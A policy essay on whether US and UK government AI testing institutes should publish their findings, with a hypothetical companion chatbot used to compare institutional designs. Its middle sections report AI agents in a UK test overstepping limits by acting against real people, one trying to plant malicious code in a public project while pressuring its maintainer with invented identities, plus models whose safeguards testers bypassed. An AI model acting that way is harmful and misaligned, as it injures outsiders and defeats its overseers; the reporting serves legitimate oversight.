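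The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if somebody told it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders, so real attacks would be harder. The institutes also found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying.

The case for secrecy is strongest for results like this one, a detailed score for a model that anyone would soon be able to download. A criminal who read the assessment would learn that Kimi K3 was better at hacking than the previous best free model and would not refuse requests for help with it. The governments published the assessment anyway, four days before the planned release. They may have judged that the benefit of warning companies outweighed the risk of informing criminals, which seems reasonable.

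That judgement is hard to reconcile with silence about closed American models, for which publication should be safer. The written findings on Kimi K3 mostly refer to the American comparison models as a group, whereas the May report on DeepSeek named each one. Officials could have a reason unrelated to criminals, since a foreign government might use a precise score for an American model to infer what the NSA can do with it. But the pattern also fits an administration that wants to publicise Chinese weaknesses and protect American companies, and the public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

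### The informal line to the White House

Two people told AP that the centre now reports informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but replied that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked his science advisers for a report on the risks of AI.

Critics told AP that the arrangement might politicise decisions about cyber and biological threats, and that findings might be altered or muted to suit the technology industry. AP reported no example of an altered finding. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre makes much the same argument for staying inside GCHQ, but it works under written procedures and an independent inspector, whereas an informal reporting line may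 leave no record for an inspector to read.

Collin Burns's successor as director of the centre resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since. Congress began asking in August why its reports had stopped. With so little money and no permanent head, the centre could have stopped publishing even if nobody had told it to, so the American case does not prove that security work alone stops a public tester from publishing. Security is still the most likely explanation, because the reported instruction came a week after the order.

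### What became of consumer testing

In May 2024 NIST launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme that examines what happens when people use an AI system in realistic conditions. It has three levels: testers check whether the system does what its developer claims, red teamers try to make it misbehave, and ordinary people then use it for everyday tasks.

The pilot used three harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones. The first was to discuss television series without revealing the plot, which stood in for protecting confidential information. The second was to plan meals for people with different diets, and the third was to give travel directions and advice. Developers volunteered applications for these tasks. The pilot's main product was a measure called the Contextual Robustness Index, which combines evidence from all three levels. The pilot did not rate the chatbots that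 families use, so it could not have replaced Common Sense Media's reports.

ARIA was meant to inform the AI Safety Institute's work, but it was a separate NIST programme. It has no part in Trump's order of June 2026, in the framework as companies described it, or in Budd's call for publication. The closest things to successors are the evaluation platform NIST launched in July and the centre's work for government buyers, and neither is a consumer rating service.

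CAISI came closest to consumer testing when it measured political censorship. It asked Kimi K2 Thinking questions on which the Chinese Communist Party has an official line, and the answers agreed with the party's talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. That matters to anyone who uses the model for news or homework. CAISI also tested GPT-5 for comparison, but the questions covered only one government's propaganda. American parents could learn more from the centre's work about bias in a Chinese model than about how American models respond to teenagers in distress.

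Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told AP that treating model safety as a matter of national security overshadows risks to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The AP story compares AI with cars, which a federal agency crash-tests before publishing the results. AI has no similar public testing, even for simple products. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only that the booking is correct may miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way, and no standard test yet catches such mistakes.

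The United States never had a flourishing consumer programme for the secret work to displace. The reports that officials halted in June mostly compared what models can do, and were useful to companies and researchers. Washington has not yet had the kind of institution the sceptics fear, one that produces consumer ratings and also runs weapons tests.

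## The United Kingdom: a security institute that publishes selectively

Britain has come closer than the United States to putting both kinds of test in one institution. Since 2023, UK AISI has tested whether models can help with weapons and cyberattacks. Its researchers have also studied whether chatbots give biased advice, change people's political views or make people depend on them. The institute still publishes results that identify the strongest American models by name, which the American centre has nearly stopped doing. UK AISI has told the public much less about which products are bad for their users.

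### A rule with no minimum

The institute's publication rule dates from February 2024. According to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent people from manipulating the tests. It aims to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national-security information.

Most of this matches the usual reasons for secrecy. Hiding the methods makes the tests harder to game, and the limit on proprietary information protects trade secrets. But "sensitive" could mean an answer that would help a poisoner, or a finding that would annoy a company or a minister. The rule also doesn't commit the institute to publishing any particular result. It could release one score in a hundred and still comply, and outsiders couldn't use the rule to work out what was missing.

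The institute has been more open about its methods than the rule suggests. In spring 2024 it released Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests, for anyone to use, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024). It kept many of its test questions private. Other testers can check that the software works, but a developer can't train a model to pass the tests by reading Inspect's code.

### Five colours and thirty nameless models

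The institute published its first technical results in May 2024, on five models that the public was already using, which it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Most of them answered more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology about as well as human experts. The institute also tested the safeguards of four of the models and got past all of them with fairly simple attacks. Green complied with up to 28% of one set of harmful requests even without an attack.

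Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that outsiders knew neither the models' names nor whether the institute had tested the latest versions. The institute gave each developer detailed findings about its own model, so Green's maker could work on the fault. Green's customers had no way of knowing that they were using it.

The colours presumably did more to keep the companies cooperative than to keep the public safe, since the usual reasons for secrecy don't explain them very well. The models were already on the market, so there was no unannounced product to protect. An attacker could have found out which model refused least by trying all five. The colours also didn't hide the models' identities well, because 95 of the hacking exercises were public. Anyone could have run those exercises on the popular models of the day and compared the scores with the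 published charts.

In the same month the institute confirmed that it had tested another model before release, but it gave no results and promised to share more "in due course". It first named models in its joint reports with the American institute, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and o1 that December. In November 2025 it discussed its tests of three more Claude models by name.

In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* pooled two years of results from more than 30 models, again without labelling any model or company. The institute said it wanted to show trends, not compare developers. It also withheld its methods for high-risk tasks and did not name the tasks in one set of laboratory tests.

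The trends themselves were alarming enough to be useful. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed more than 40%. In one study, non-experts who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for instance, about 54% of the model group would have.

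Planners and legislators can act on such figures without knowing whose models they describe, but a business choosing a chatbot for its staff needs to know which result belongs to which model. For example, the institute's experts got past the safeguards of every system they tested, but one system took 10 minutes and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours.

Pooling the results also protected some companies better than others. The charts show the best model at each date, plotted by release date, so a reader with a list of launches can probably guess the leaders. The models with the weakest safeguards, which customers most need to hear about, are harder to identify.

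### Claude Mythos Preview by name

In April 2026 the institute published detailed results for a single model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model solved 73% of the expert-level hacking exercises it was given. No model had solved any of those before April 2025. It also attempted the same kind of 32-step attack on a simulated company network that Kimi K3 later faced, completing it in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

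A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the average number of steps is the better comparison. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also warns that the network had no active defenders and that setting off alarms carried no penalty. In a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, the model got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never reached the machinery.

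The institute did not publish the private exercises or the transcripts, and did not list what it had left out. Otherwise the post comes close to a redacted report with a named score. The best reason to publish a score like this one is to warn defenders. The post also suggested how organisations could respond, for example by installing security updates and controlling access to their systems, and referred them to the National Cyber Security Centre for more advice.

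The figures went out of date quickly. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026) reported in May that a newer version of Mythos had completed all of the institute's attack simulations. In November 2025 the institute had estimated that the length of hacking task AI models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. The first rate means almost threefold growth in a year, and the second almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. An institute that had waited a year to publish would have given hospitals and companies a badly misleading forecast.

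### The institute reports its own accident

The August report described an incident in the institute's own tests. The institute was comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them, with internet access on and the developers' hacking filters off. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system. In ten of the 122 runs, an AI agent had acted against real people or organisations outside the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused.

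The institute's figures, together with a count from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), give this breakdown:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 misbehaved in about one run in five, but that rate is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. Some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules.

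The institute disclosed the incident on 4 August, a week after discovering it. In its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI admitted that it had allowed internet access without any monitoring designed to follow the test in real time. It named the two models that had misbehaved but not the other five, the software project or the people whom the agents had approached. Withholding the people's names protects them. Naming the other five models would have shown readers which ones had stayed within bounds, though this would have been weak evidence because each model had an average of about nine runs.

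According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a 35-page technical report accompanied the announcement, and some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the developers' products. The institute planned an independent review by METR but declined interview requests for Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. In that article, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre, said, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, agreed about the monitoring but thought that disclosing the incident was right.

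On 23 October AISI (2026) published a second investigation, and Anthropic published its own on the same day. The institute's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the test as a simulation. It found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar but less striking results. Anthropic replayed the original run from one point in the transcript. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reported that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

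On 28 September AISI had also reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out this kind of unsanctioned attack on other people's software more often in simulations than the company's earlier models did. AISI named the model in the headline.

These reports are good evidence that an institute can publish unflattering findings about companies whose cooperation it needs. But the named results listed on AISI's blog in 2026 are nearly all about hacking, or about models that act outside their instructions. This may be justified, because thousands of organisations can respond to a warning about hacking by updating their software, while few people could act on a named score for biological weapons.

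### From biased career advice to lonely users

Some of the institute's earliest work looked like consumer testing. For the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, its researchers tested the career advice a language model gave to fictional teenagers with different interests and backgrounds. The model, which the institute did not name, played the part of a friend. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, the figures were 13% and 74%.

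When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The career-advice test would presumably now fall outside its work. A finding about would-be diplomats could not help anyone build a weapon, so secrecy does not explain the change. Still, families who might have learned something from more such tests are no better off than if officials had classified the results.

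The institute continued its research on persuasion, and the journal *Science* published its study in December 2025. In large experiments, its researchers had people discuss politics with various models and measured how much the participants' opinions changed. Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model specifically to persuade had a bigger effect than making it larger. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

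Another of the institute's studies was more reassuring. It found that 32% of British chatbot users had used one to look into election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. It also found that chatbots and ordinary internet searches improved people's political knowledge by almost the same amount. The institute acknowledged that other studies had found more misinformation.

The institute also surveyed 2,028 people in Britain about emotional reliance on AI. A third had used it for emotional support or company in the past year, 8% did so every week and 4% every day. Its researchers then looked at a Reddit forum for Character.AI, which offers conversations with artificial characters. When the service broke down one day in June, posts rose to more than 30 times the usual rate of about 33 an hour, and many people described anxiety or lost sleep. Any popular service gets complaints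 when it fails, and people who post on a fan forum are probably keener than most users. The survey is therefore better evidence of how common the habit is, though the posts better show that some people suffer.

This research is about consumer harm, but it does little of what a consumer-facing evaluation is for. A parent learns that many people confide in chatbots, but not which chatbot responds badly to a distressed teenager. A regulator gets a reason to look into the subject but no product to investigate. Even the models that lost the most accuracy in the persuasion work appear only as A and C in the trends report. Other researchers gain the most, because they can repeat the studies.

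RealityTest, a benchmark from June 2026, comes closer to a product test. It checks in five languages whether AI systems disclose what they are when a user asks. Somebody could use it to rate chatbots by name, and the institute could do the same with the study of chatbot flattery it published that spring. Its staff can run surveys and randomised trials on a scale that a charity would struggle to afford, and ratings of companion apps would not help terrorists, but the institute has no instruction to rate products.

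Product ratings would also require a different kind of test. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that testing a model isn't enough to establish whether the products built on it are safe for people in real conditions. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* also reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute had criticised the AI Safety Institute's dependence on companies' consent.

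### Whose permission the institute needs

The institute still depends on voluntary agreements with the leading developers for access to advanced models, as The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) noted in October.

The companies have so far accepted being named in the institute's hacking results, but this doesn't show that they would accept named consumer ratings from the same body. Anthropic let the institute test Mythos 5 after the April report on Mythos Preview, and it cooperated in the investigation of the incident. But a report that a model is very good at hacking also advertises its capability and may help the company sell it to governments and security firms, while a report that a chatbot encourages lonely people to stay online all night has no such benefit.

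The companies may also influence what the institute publishes. Its rule restricts proprietary information, and it can hardly apply that rule without hearing from the developer what is proprietary. Both October investigations were published on the same day, which shows that the institute and Anthropic coordinated at least the timing. Readers can't see whether a company asked for other changes. The institute could state in each report who read the draft, what they asked it to cut and whether it agreed. Common Sense Media makes a similar disclosure, telling readers that companies may correct facts but not edit findings.

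Security officials have also advised the institute. In 2024 its advisory board included the director of GCHQ and the deputy national security adviser. They did not run the institute, but an outsider who suspects that a report is missing could see their influence as one more possible explanation.

Anybody can request the institute's records under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, because the institute is part of a government department. This gives outsiders some leverage, but the Act's exemptions closely fit weapons testing. The department can refuse to release anything that GCHQ supplied, however strong the public interest. It can also withhold records to protect national security or a company's commercial interests, but then it must weigh the public interest in disclosure. Anyone refused can complain to the Information Commissioner, who can order the department to release the record.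 A weapons score based on GCHQ's knowledge would probably stay secret. The department would find it harder to withhold a finding about lonely chatbot users, though it could do so if the institute still planned to publish it.

Britain also depends on the US government, because most of the strongest models are American. When the US government lifted its June restrictions on Mythos 5, Anthropic restored access for a limited group of approved American organisations, according to Kumari. The institute was testing Mythos 5 by 25 July, so it was not shut out for long.

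In September the US government reportedly asked developers to let American agencies test new models first. Going second could leave UK AISI with much less time for testing. Suppose a developer allows 45 days for outside testing and the American agencies take 30, the maximum in Trump's voluntary framework. The remaining 15 days would be enough for UK AISI's automated tests and perhaps some manual ones, but its full red teaming can take several weeks. The institute would also find any serious fault only days before launch.

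The institute can test open-weight models without a developer's permission. In July 2026 it found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models had been four to seven months earlier. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek was eight months behind, but it was measuring general ability. If Britain lost all its early access, it could still measure what the strongest models can do to a computer network, roughly half a year late.

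## One body, two bodies or a divided body

UK AISI decides for itself which results to publish, and its American counterpart largely stopped publishing after security officials reportedly told it to. A legislature that wanted both kinds of test, and wanted to leave less to officials' discretion, could choose from four designs:

- a single institute that applies one publication rule to all its work;
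- a divided institute, in which the law requires the consumer division to publish but not the security division;
- twin institutes with separate heads and budgets, which share methods and some staff;
- a government body for the secret tests, with outside evaluators such as charities and universities doing the public ones.

| | Single institute | Divided institute | Twin institutes | Government body and outside evaluators |
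|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models and classified knowledge | Good for both kinds of test | Good for both, if the divisions can share | Good for the security institute; the consumer institute needs its own legal right | Good for the government body; outsiders mostly test what is on sale |
| Credibility of silence | Poor: security could explain any gap | Good, if the deadline and the list of products are public | Good: the consumer institute has few secrets | Mixed: nobody has to test any particular product |
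| Use of scarce experts | Best | Good | Fair: some jobs exist twice | Weakest: outsiders compete for the same people with less money |
| Resistance to political pressure | Poor | Fair: officials would have to break the law, but one director runs both divisions | Fair: two directors, perhaps under one minister | Good against ministers, weaker against donors and companies |
| Products that fall under both tests | Easy to notice and easy to bury | Easy to notice, but the law must say what to publish | The institutes need a procedure for warning each other | Easy to miss |

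Access to models depends more on the law than on the number of testing bodies. Parliament or Congress could give any public body the right to demand it. Outside evaluators are in the weakest position when they need more than an ordinary user account. Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted the work of independent evaluation firms, but the companies can limit those firms' access or stop using them, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

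Testers can also share experts while following different rules on publication. In NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation programme, an organisation can supply its own test data and have NIST run leading models on it. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) says that NIST will publish the results and that the data stays out of the models' training sets. A children's charity could therefore supply hidden test conversations without hiring engineers to run models on them, though it would still have to test the finished app itself.

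### A companion chatbot that fails both tests

Suppose a companion chatbot called Wren, already on sale, undergoes both kinds of test in the same month. By day 10, consumer testers using teenagers' accounts have found that it sometimes encourages users to hide an eating disorder from their parents. By day 12, chemists have found that the underlying model, with its safeguards removed, answers weapons-related questions about as well as experts do. They also find that one role-playing prompt gets the version on sale to reveal some of the same chemistry. The same prompt produced the worst advice to teenagers. The developer needs until day 90 to fix the chemistry problem.

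By day 12 in every design, the developer knows about both faults and the security agencies know about the chemistry fault. The designs differ in what everybody else learns. In this example, consumer testers always give the developer two weeks to correct factual errors in the draft. In the twin design, the security institute then gets another week to check it. In the divided institute, the law allows the consumer division 30 days to publish.

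| Design | Consumer testers learn about the chemistry | Security testers learn about the advice | Parents see Wren's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single institute | Day 12 | Day 10 | Day 90, or never |
| Divided institute | Day 12, but only staff with clearance | Day 10 | By day 40 |
| Twin institutes | After day 24, if the security institute asks for a cut | Day 24, from the draft | Day 31 |
| Government body and outside evaluators | Probably never | Day 24, with everybody else | Day 24 |

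The director of the single institute has two findings about one product, and one of them is sensitive. If the publication rule lets her withhold sensitive information, the easiest course is to hold the whole report until the developer has fixed everything. A rule requiring her to publish all results would force her to print the prompt. The legislature would therefore soon add a security exception, which she could apply to Wren.

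If teenagers have 100,000 conversations a day with Wren and one in 2,000 contains the harmful advice, that is 50 harmful conversations a day, or 3,300 during the delay from day 24 to day 90. Publication on day 24 wouldn't prevent all of these, and the developer might fix the advice before day 90 without it. But parents who could have deleted the app on day 24 wouldn't have known they had a reason to.

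In the divided institute, security officials could cut only the prompt and the transcripts from the consumer report. The deadline for publishing the rest would have to be counted from the start of testing, or at least from a date announced beforehand. Otherwise a nervous director could keep ordering more tests and say the work wasn't finished.

With twin institutes, staff at the consumer institute don't know that the prompt also produces dangerous chemistry, so they may print it as an example of how Wren goes wrong. A week-long check by the security institute would catch this, but people without clearance would learn which prompt is dangerous from the request to cut it. The consumer institute could avoid both problems by never printing a prompt that still gets past a product's safeguards, whatever the subject.

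A charity could publish first, because no official has to see its report. But it could also print the prompt 66 days before the developer fixes the chemistry problem. The developer might ask it not to, but the charity couldn't easily tell whether the developer was protecting the public or itself. The government body could offer to check charities' drafts confidentially. Charities would be more likely to accept if the body promised never to delay the publication of a name or a rating, much as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre promises to disclose flaws that outsiders report to it.

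None of these designs requires telling the public about the chemistry. The security testers could publish a named verdict after day 90, when it would help an attacker much less. Parents don't need that verdict to decide about Wren, but legislators might want to know that a chatbot sold as a friend for teenagers had expert knowledge of dangerous chemistry.

### Proposals to strengthen the American centre

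Few of the reforms proposed in 2026 include much detail about who would publish what. The proposal closest to a divided institute comes from Jake Taylor, who helped set up the federal AI safety effort at NIST in 2023 and now runs the company Axiomatic AI. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) proposed that CAISI publish a "public tier" of evaluations alongside the government's classified process. The public tier would begin with biodefence, child safety and ways of tracing AI-generated material, subjects on which NIST already works with outside groups. The evaluations would cover what a system does reliably, where it fails and how much remains unmeasured.

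Taylor also wanted federal agencies to require evidence from these public tests when they buy AI, which would give companies a commercial reason to take part. He asked Congress to fund the teams that would work inside AI companies, but he did not ask it to pass a law requiring the centre to publish. An instruction like the one reported in June could therefore stop his public tier too.

He cited cryptography, where the algorithms that protect federal systems are public, to answer the objection that published tests show an adversary what to evade. The comparison works well for testing methods but badly for test questions. A public encryption algorithm remains safe because each user has a secret key, but a published test question has no equivalent protection.

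OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) also proposed strengthening CAISI by making it permanent, giving it access to classified computers and eventually requiring it to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. The developer would have to "publicly disclose evaluation findings and how they responded".

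The duty to publish would therefore fall on the tested company. OpenAI's newsletter, *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority*, said the evaluations should help the public as well as policymakers understand the models. Wren's developer would write the public account of its own chemistry result. It might not have to mention the advice to teenagers, because OpenAI's plan leaves youth protection to the states.

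In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) pointed out the same gap in scope: OpenAI's definition of safety leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and other consumer harms. She also objected that companies would decide what to cut from their own transparency reports, under categories "broad enough to absorb almost anything". She wanted each company to file an uncut version confidentially with a regulator, and she wanted someone to have the authority to settle disputes about the cuts. A similar procedure would suit the developer's summary of a CAISI evaluation.

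### Private auditors with a public referee

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (28 September 2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, pay them through an industry fee and assign them to companies. A company could no longer choose a friendly auditor, and an auditor wouldn't lose a client for writing a harsh report. But the fee would be voluntary, so a company that expected a bad result could presumably stay out.

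In their memo, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh prefer private auditors partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. If they are right, a legal barrier between two divisions of an American agency may protect the consumer division less than its designers hope. The memo's four main recommendations cover government oversight, accreditation, funding and the assignment of auditors. They do not include a duty to publish the audits, although Congress could make that a condition of accreditation.

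Khan doubted that private auditors were necessary for the most advanced models. Accredited assessors are useful when a government has more assessments than it can handle, but there are only about five leading developers. Government staff could assess them directly, without taking the developers' money, and would be closer to the classified data. Her argument applies best to weapons tests. Thousands of companies can build a chatbot on somebody else's model, so consumer testing has enough volume to make outside evaluators useful.

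### What Congress has in front of it

In September 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which they had introduced a year earlier. They wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The bill would create a testing programme in the Energy Department, the NNSA's parent department. Developers of the largest models would have to take part and hand over code, training data or the model itself on request. A developer that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

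That would settle the question of access for security tests, but the bill gives the public very little information. It calls for "standardized and classified testing", a formal report to each developer, and a plan for permanent oversight that the Energy Secretary would send to Congress and update every year. No clause requires the department to publish any results. The bill also asks for assessments by independent third parties "to maintain transparency", but these would be classified, so the transparency must be limited to people with clearance.

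The programme would cover more than weapons, since the incidents it is supposed to predict include a "significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". A classified test could therefore produce evidence that a model was harming job applicants, even though that evidence would be no use to an attacker. This arrangement is close to the single institute with one rule, which here is secrecy.

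The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July with four colleagues from both parties, relies on private bodies for dangerous-capability work. Large developers would have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. The largest would also need an assessment by an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. The department could withdraw the licence if the organisation lost its independence from the industry, and could set standards for how companies justify their redactions.

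This bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Wren might qualify because of its chemistry capabilities, but not because it harmed teenagers one at a time, however many there were. According to BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service, the bill leaves consumer protection and the protection of minors to the states.

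Senate leaders were meanwhile negotiating their own bill. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the bill might let the Commerce Secretary send government auditors to test companies' products. The reported terms did not include a rule on publishing the auditors' findings. President Trump suggested he wouldn't sign such a bill, because he thought existing powers were enough.

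Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, addressed catastrophic risks and the protection of children in one plan in October. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, NIST would write standards for the catastrophic risks, government and independent experts would test the models, and developers would have to disclose material safety and security risks. The company would make the disclosures, as in OpenAI's plan. Senators left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive bill.

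The consumer groups Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media have joined the campaign for security testing. Both signed a letter to the Senate on 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), that asked for "substantive, transparent, and independent evaluations" of advanced models. It did not specify who should publish the results. The letter concentrated on catastrophic risks and mentioned safety rules for children's chatbots as one of several further measures for Congress to consider. Although both groups test consumer products, they did not use the letter to ask for a public institute that rates them.

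The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. That regulator could be a single institute or a divided one. If the bill let it demand access to models, it would have a power that UK AISI lacks. A requirement to publish its consumer findings by a fixed date would matter more to a parent worried about Wren.

### Would separation produce two weak bodies?

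Running two testing bodies instead of one would take a larger share of a small budget than of a large one. CAISI had about $15 million for 2026, counting half of a two-year government loan, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI-policy publication Transformer. If any testing body had to spend $4 million on managers, lawyers and computers before it tested anything, one institute with $15 million would have $11 million left for testing, while two sharing the same money would have $7 million, or 36% less. If Congress provided the $100 million in an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the loss would be only about 4%.

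Money seems to buy better testing. Transformer reported that UK AISI had nearly six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. It also noted that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each listed several weaknesses that UK AISI had found and none that CAISI had found. These lists are only a rough measure, because companies choose what to report and CAISI may give them findings that nobody can publish.

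But the two kinds of testing compete for only some of the same resources. Khan expected a government evaluator's main costs to be specialists whom industry also wants to hire and secure computers for classified work. A consumer institute would need some of those specialists but hardly any of the secure computers. She also warned that a new agency may achieve little if it has to build several unfamiliar functions at once. Adding consumer ratings to a security centre that is not yet established could leave one weak body doing both jobs.

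A body's strength also depends on whether anyone has to consider its findings. CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence when the Commerce Department restricted Mythos and Fable in June, although Transformer's sources thought highly of its staff. Merging more functions into CAISI would not have given its evaluations more influence, but a law setting out its duties might have.

### When security and publication collide

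Honest security officials can still prevail inside a combined institute. If an official approves a report and somebody uses it in an attack, investigators will find the approval, but few people will ever connect a delayed report to a teenager who came to harm. Any cautious official in the job will therefore delay a report whenever he is unsure.

The American events of June fit this pattern. The halt to CAISI's reports came as security officials gained influence over testing. According to the article Hindustan Times reprinted, a new national-security memo discussed AI threats but did not list CAISI among the bodies responsible. Analysts told the newspaper that public reporting was unlikely to continue if security agencies took more control. UK AISI still publishes named results about hacking, but it has not had to choose between a security interest and a consumer rating.

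Separating the two kinds of testing helps only if the consumer body can keep publishing when security officials object. It may not be able to if both bodies report to the same minister. Even a legal duty to publish is no guarantee, since the American nuclear regulator had one and still withheld information after 2001. Outside evaluators are the hardest to silence, but a rating programme that depends on donations may not last.

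A public body could get some of the same protection from a deadline after which it publishes by default. OpenAI's plan already has a deadline that favours companies, because the model goes on sale if CAISI is too slow. For the consumer report, a legislature could require the body to publish Wren's name and rating on day 40 unless a named official had signed an order to stop it, with reasons that an independent reviewer could read. If a teenager came to harm during the delay, investigators would then be able to see who had signed that order too.
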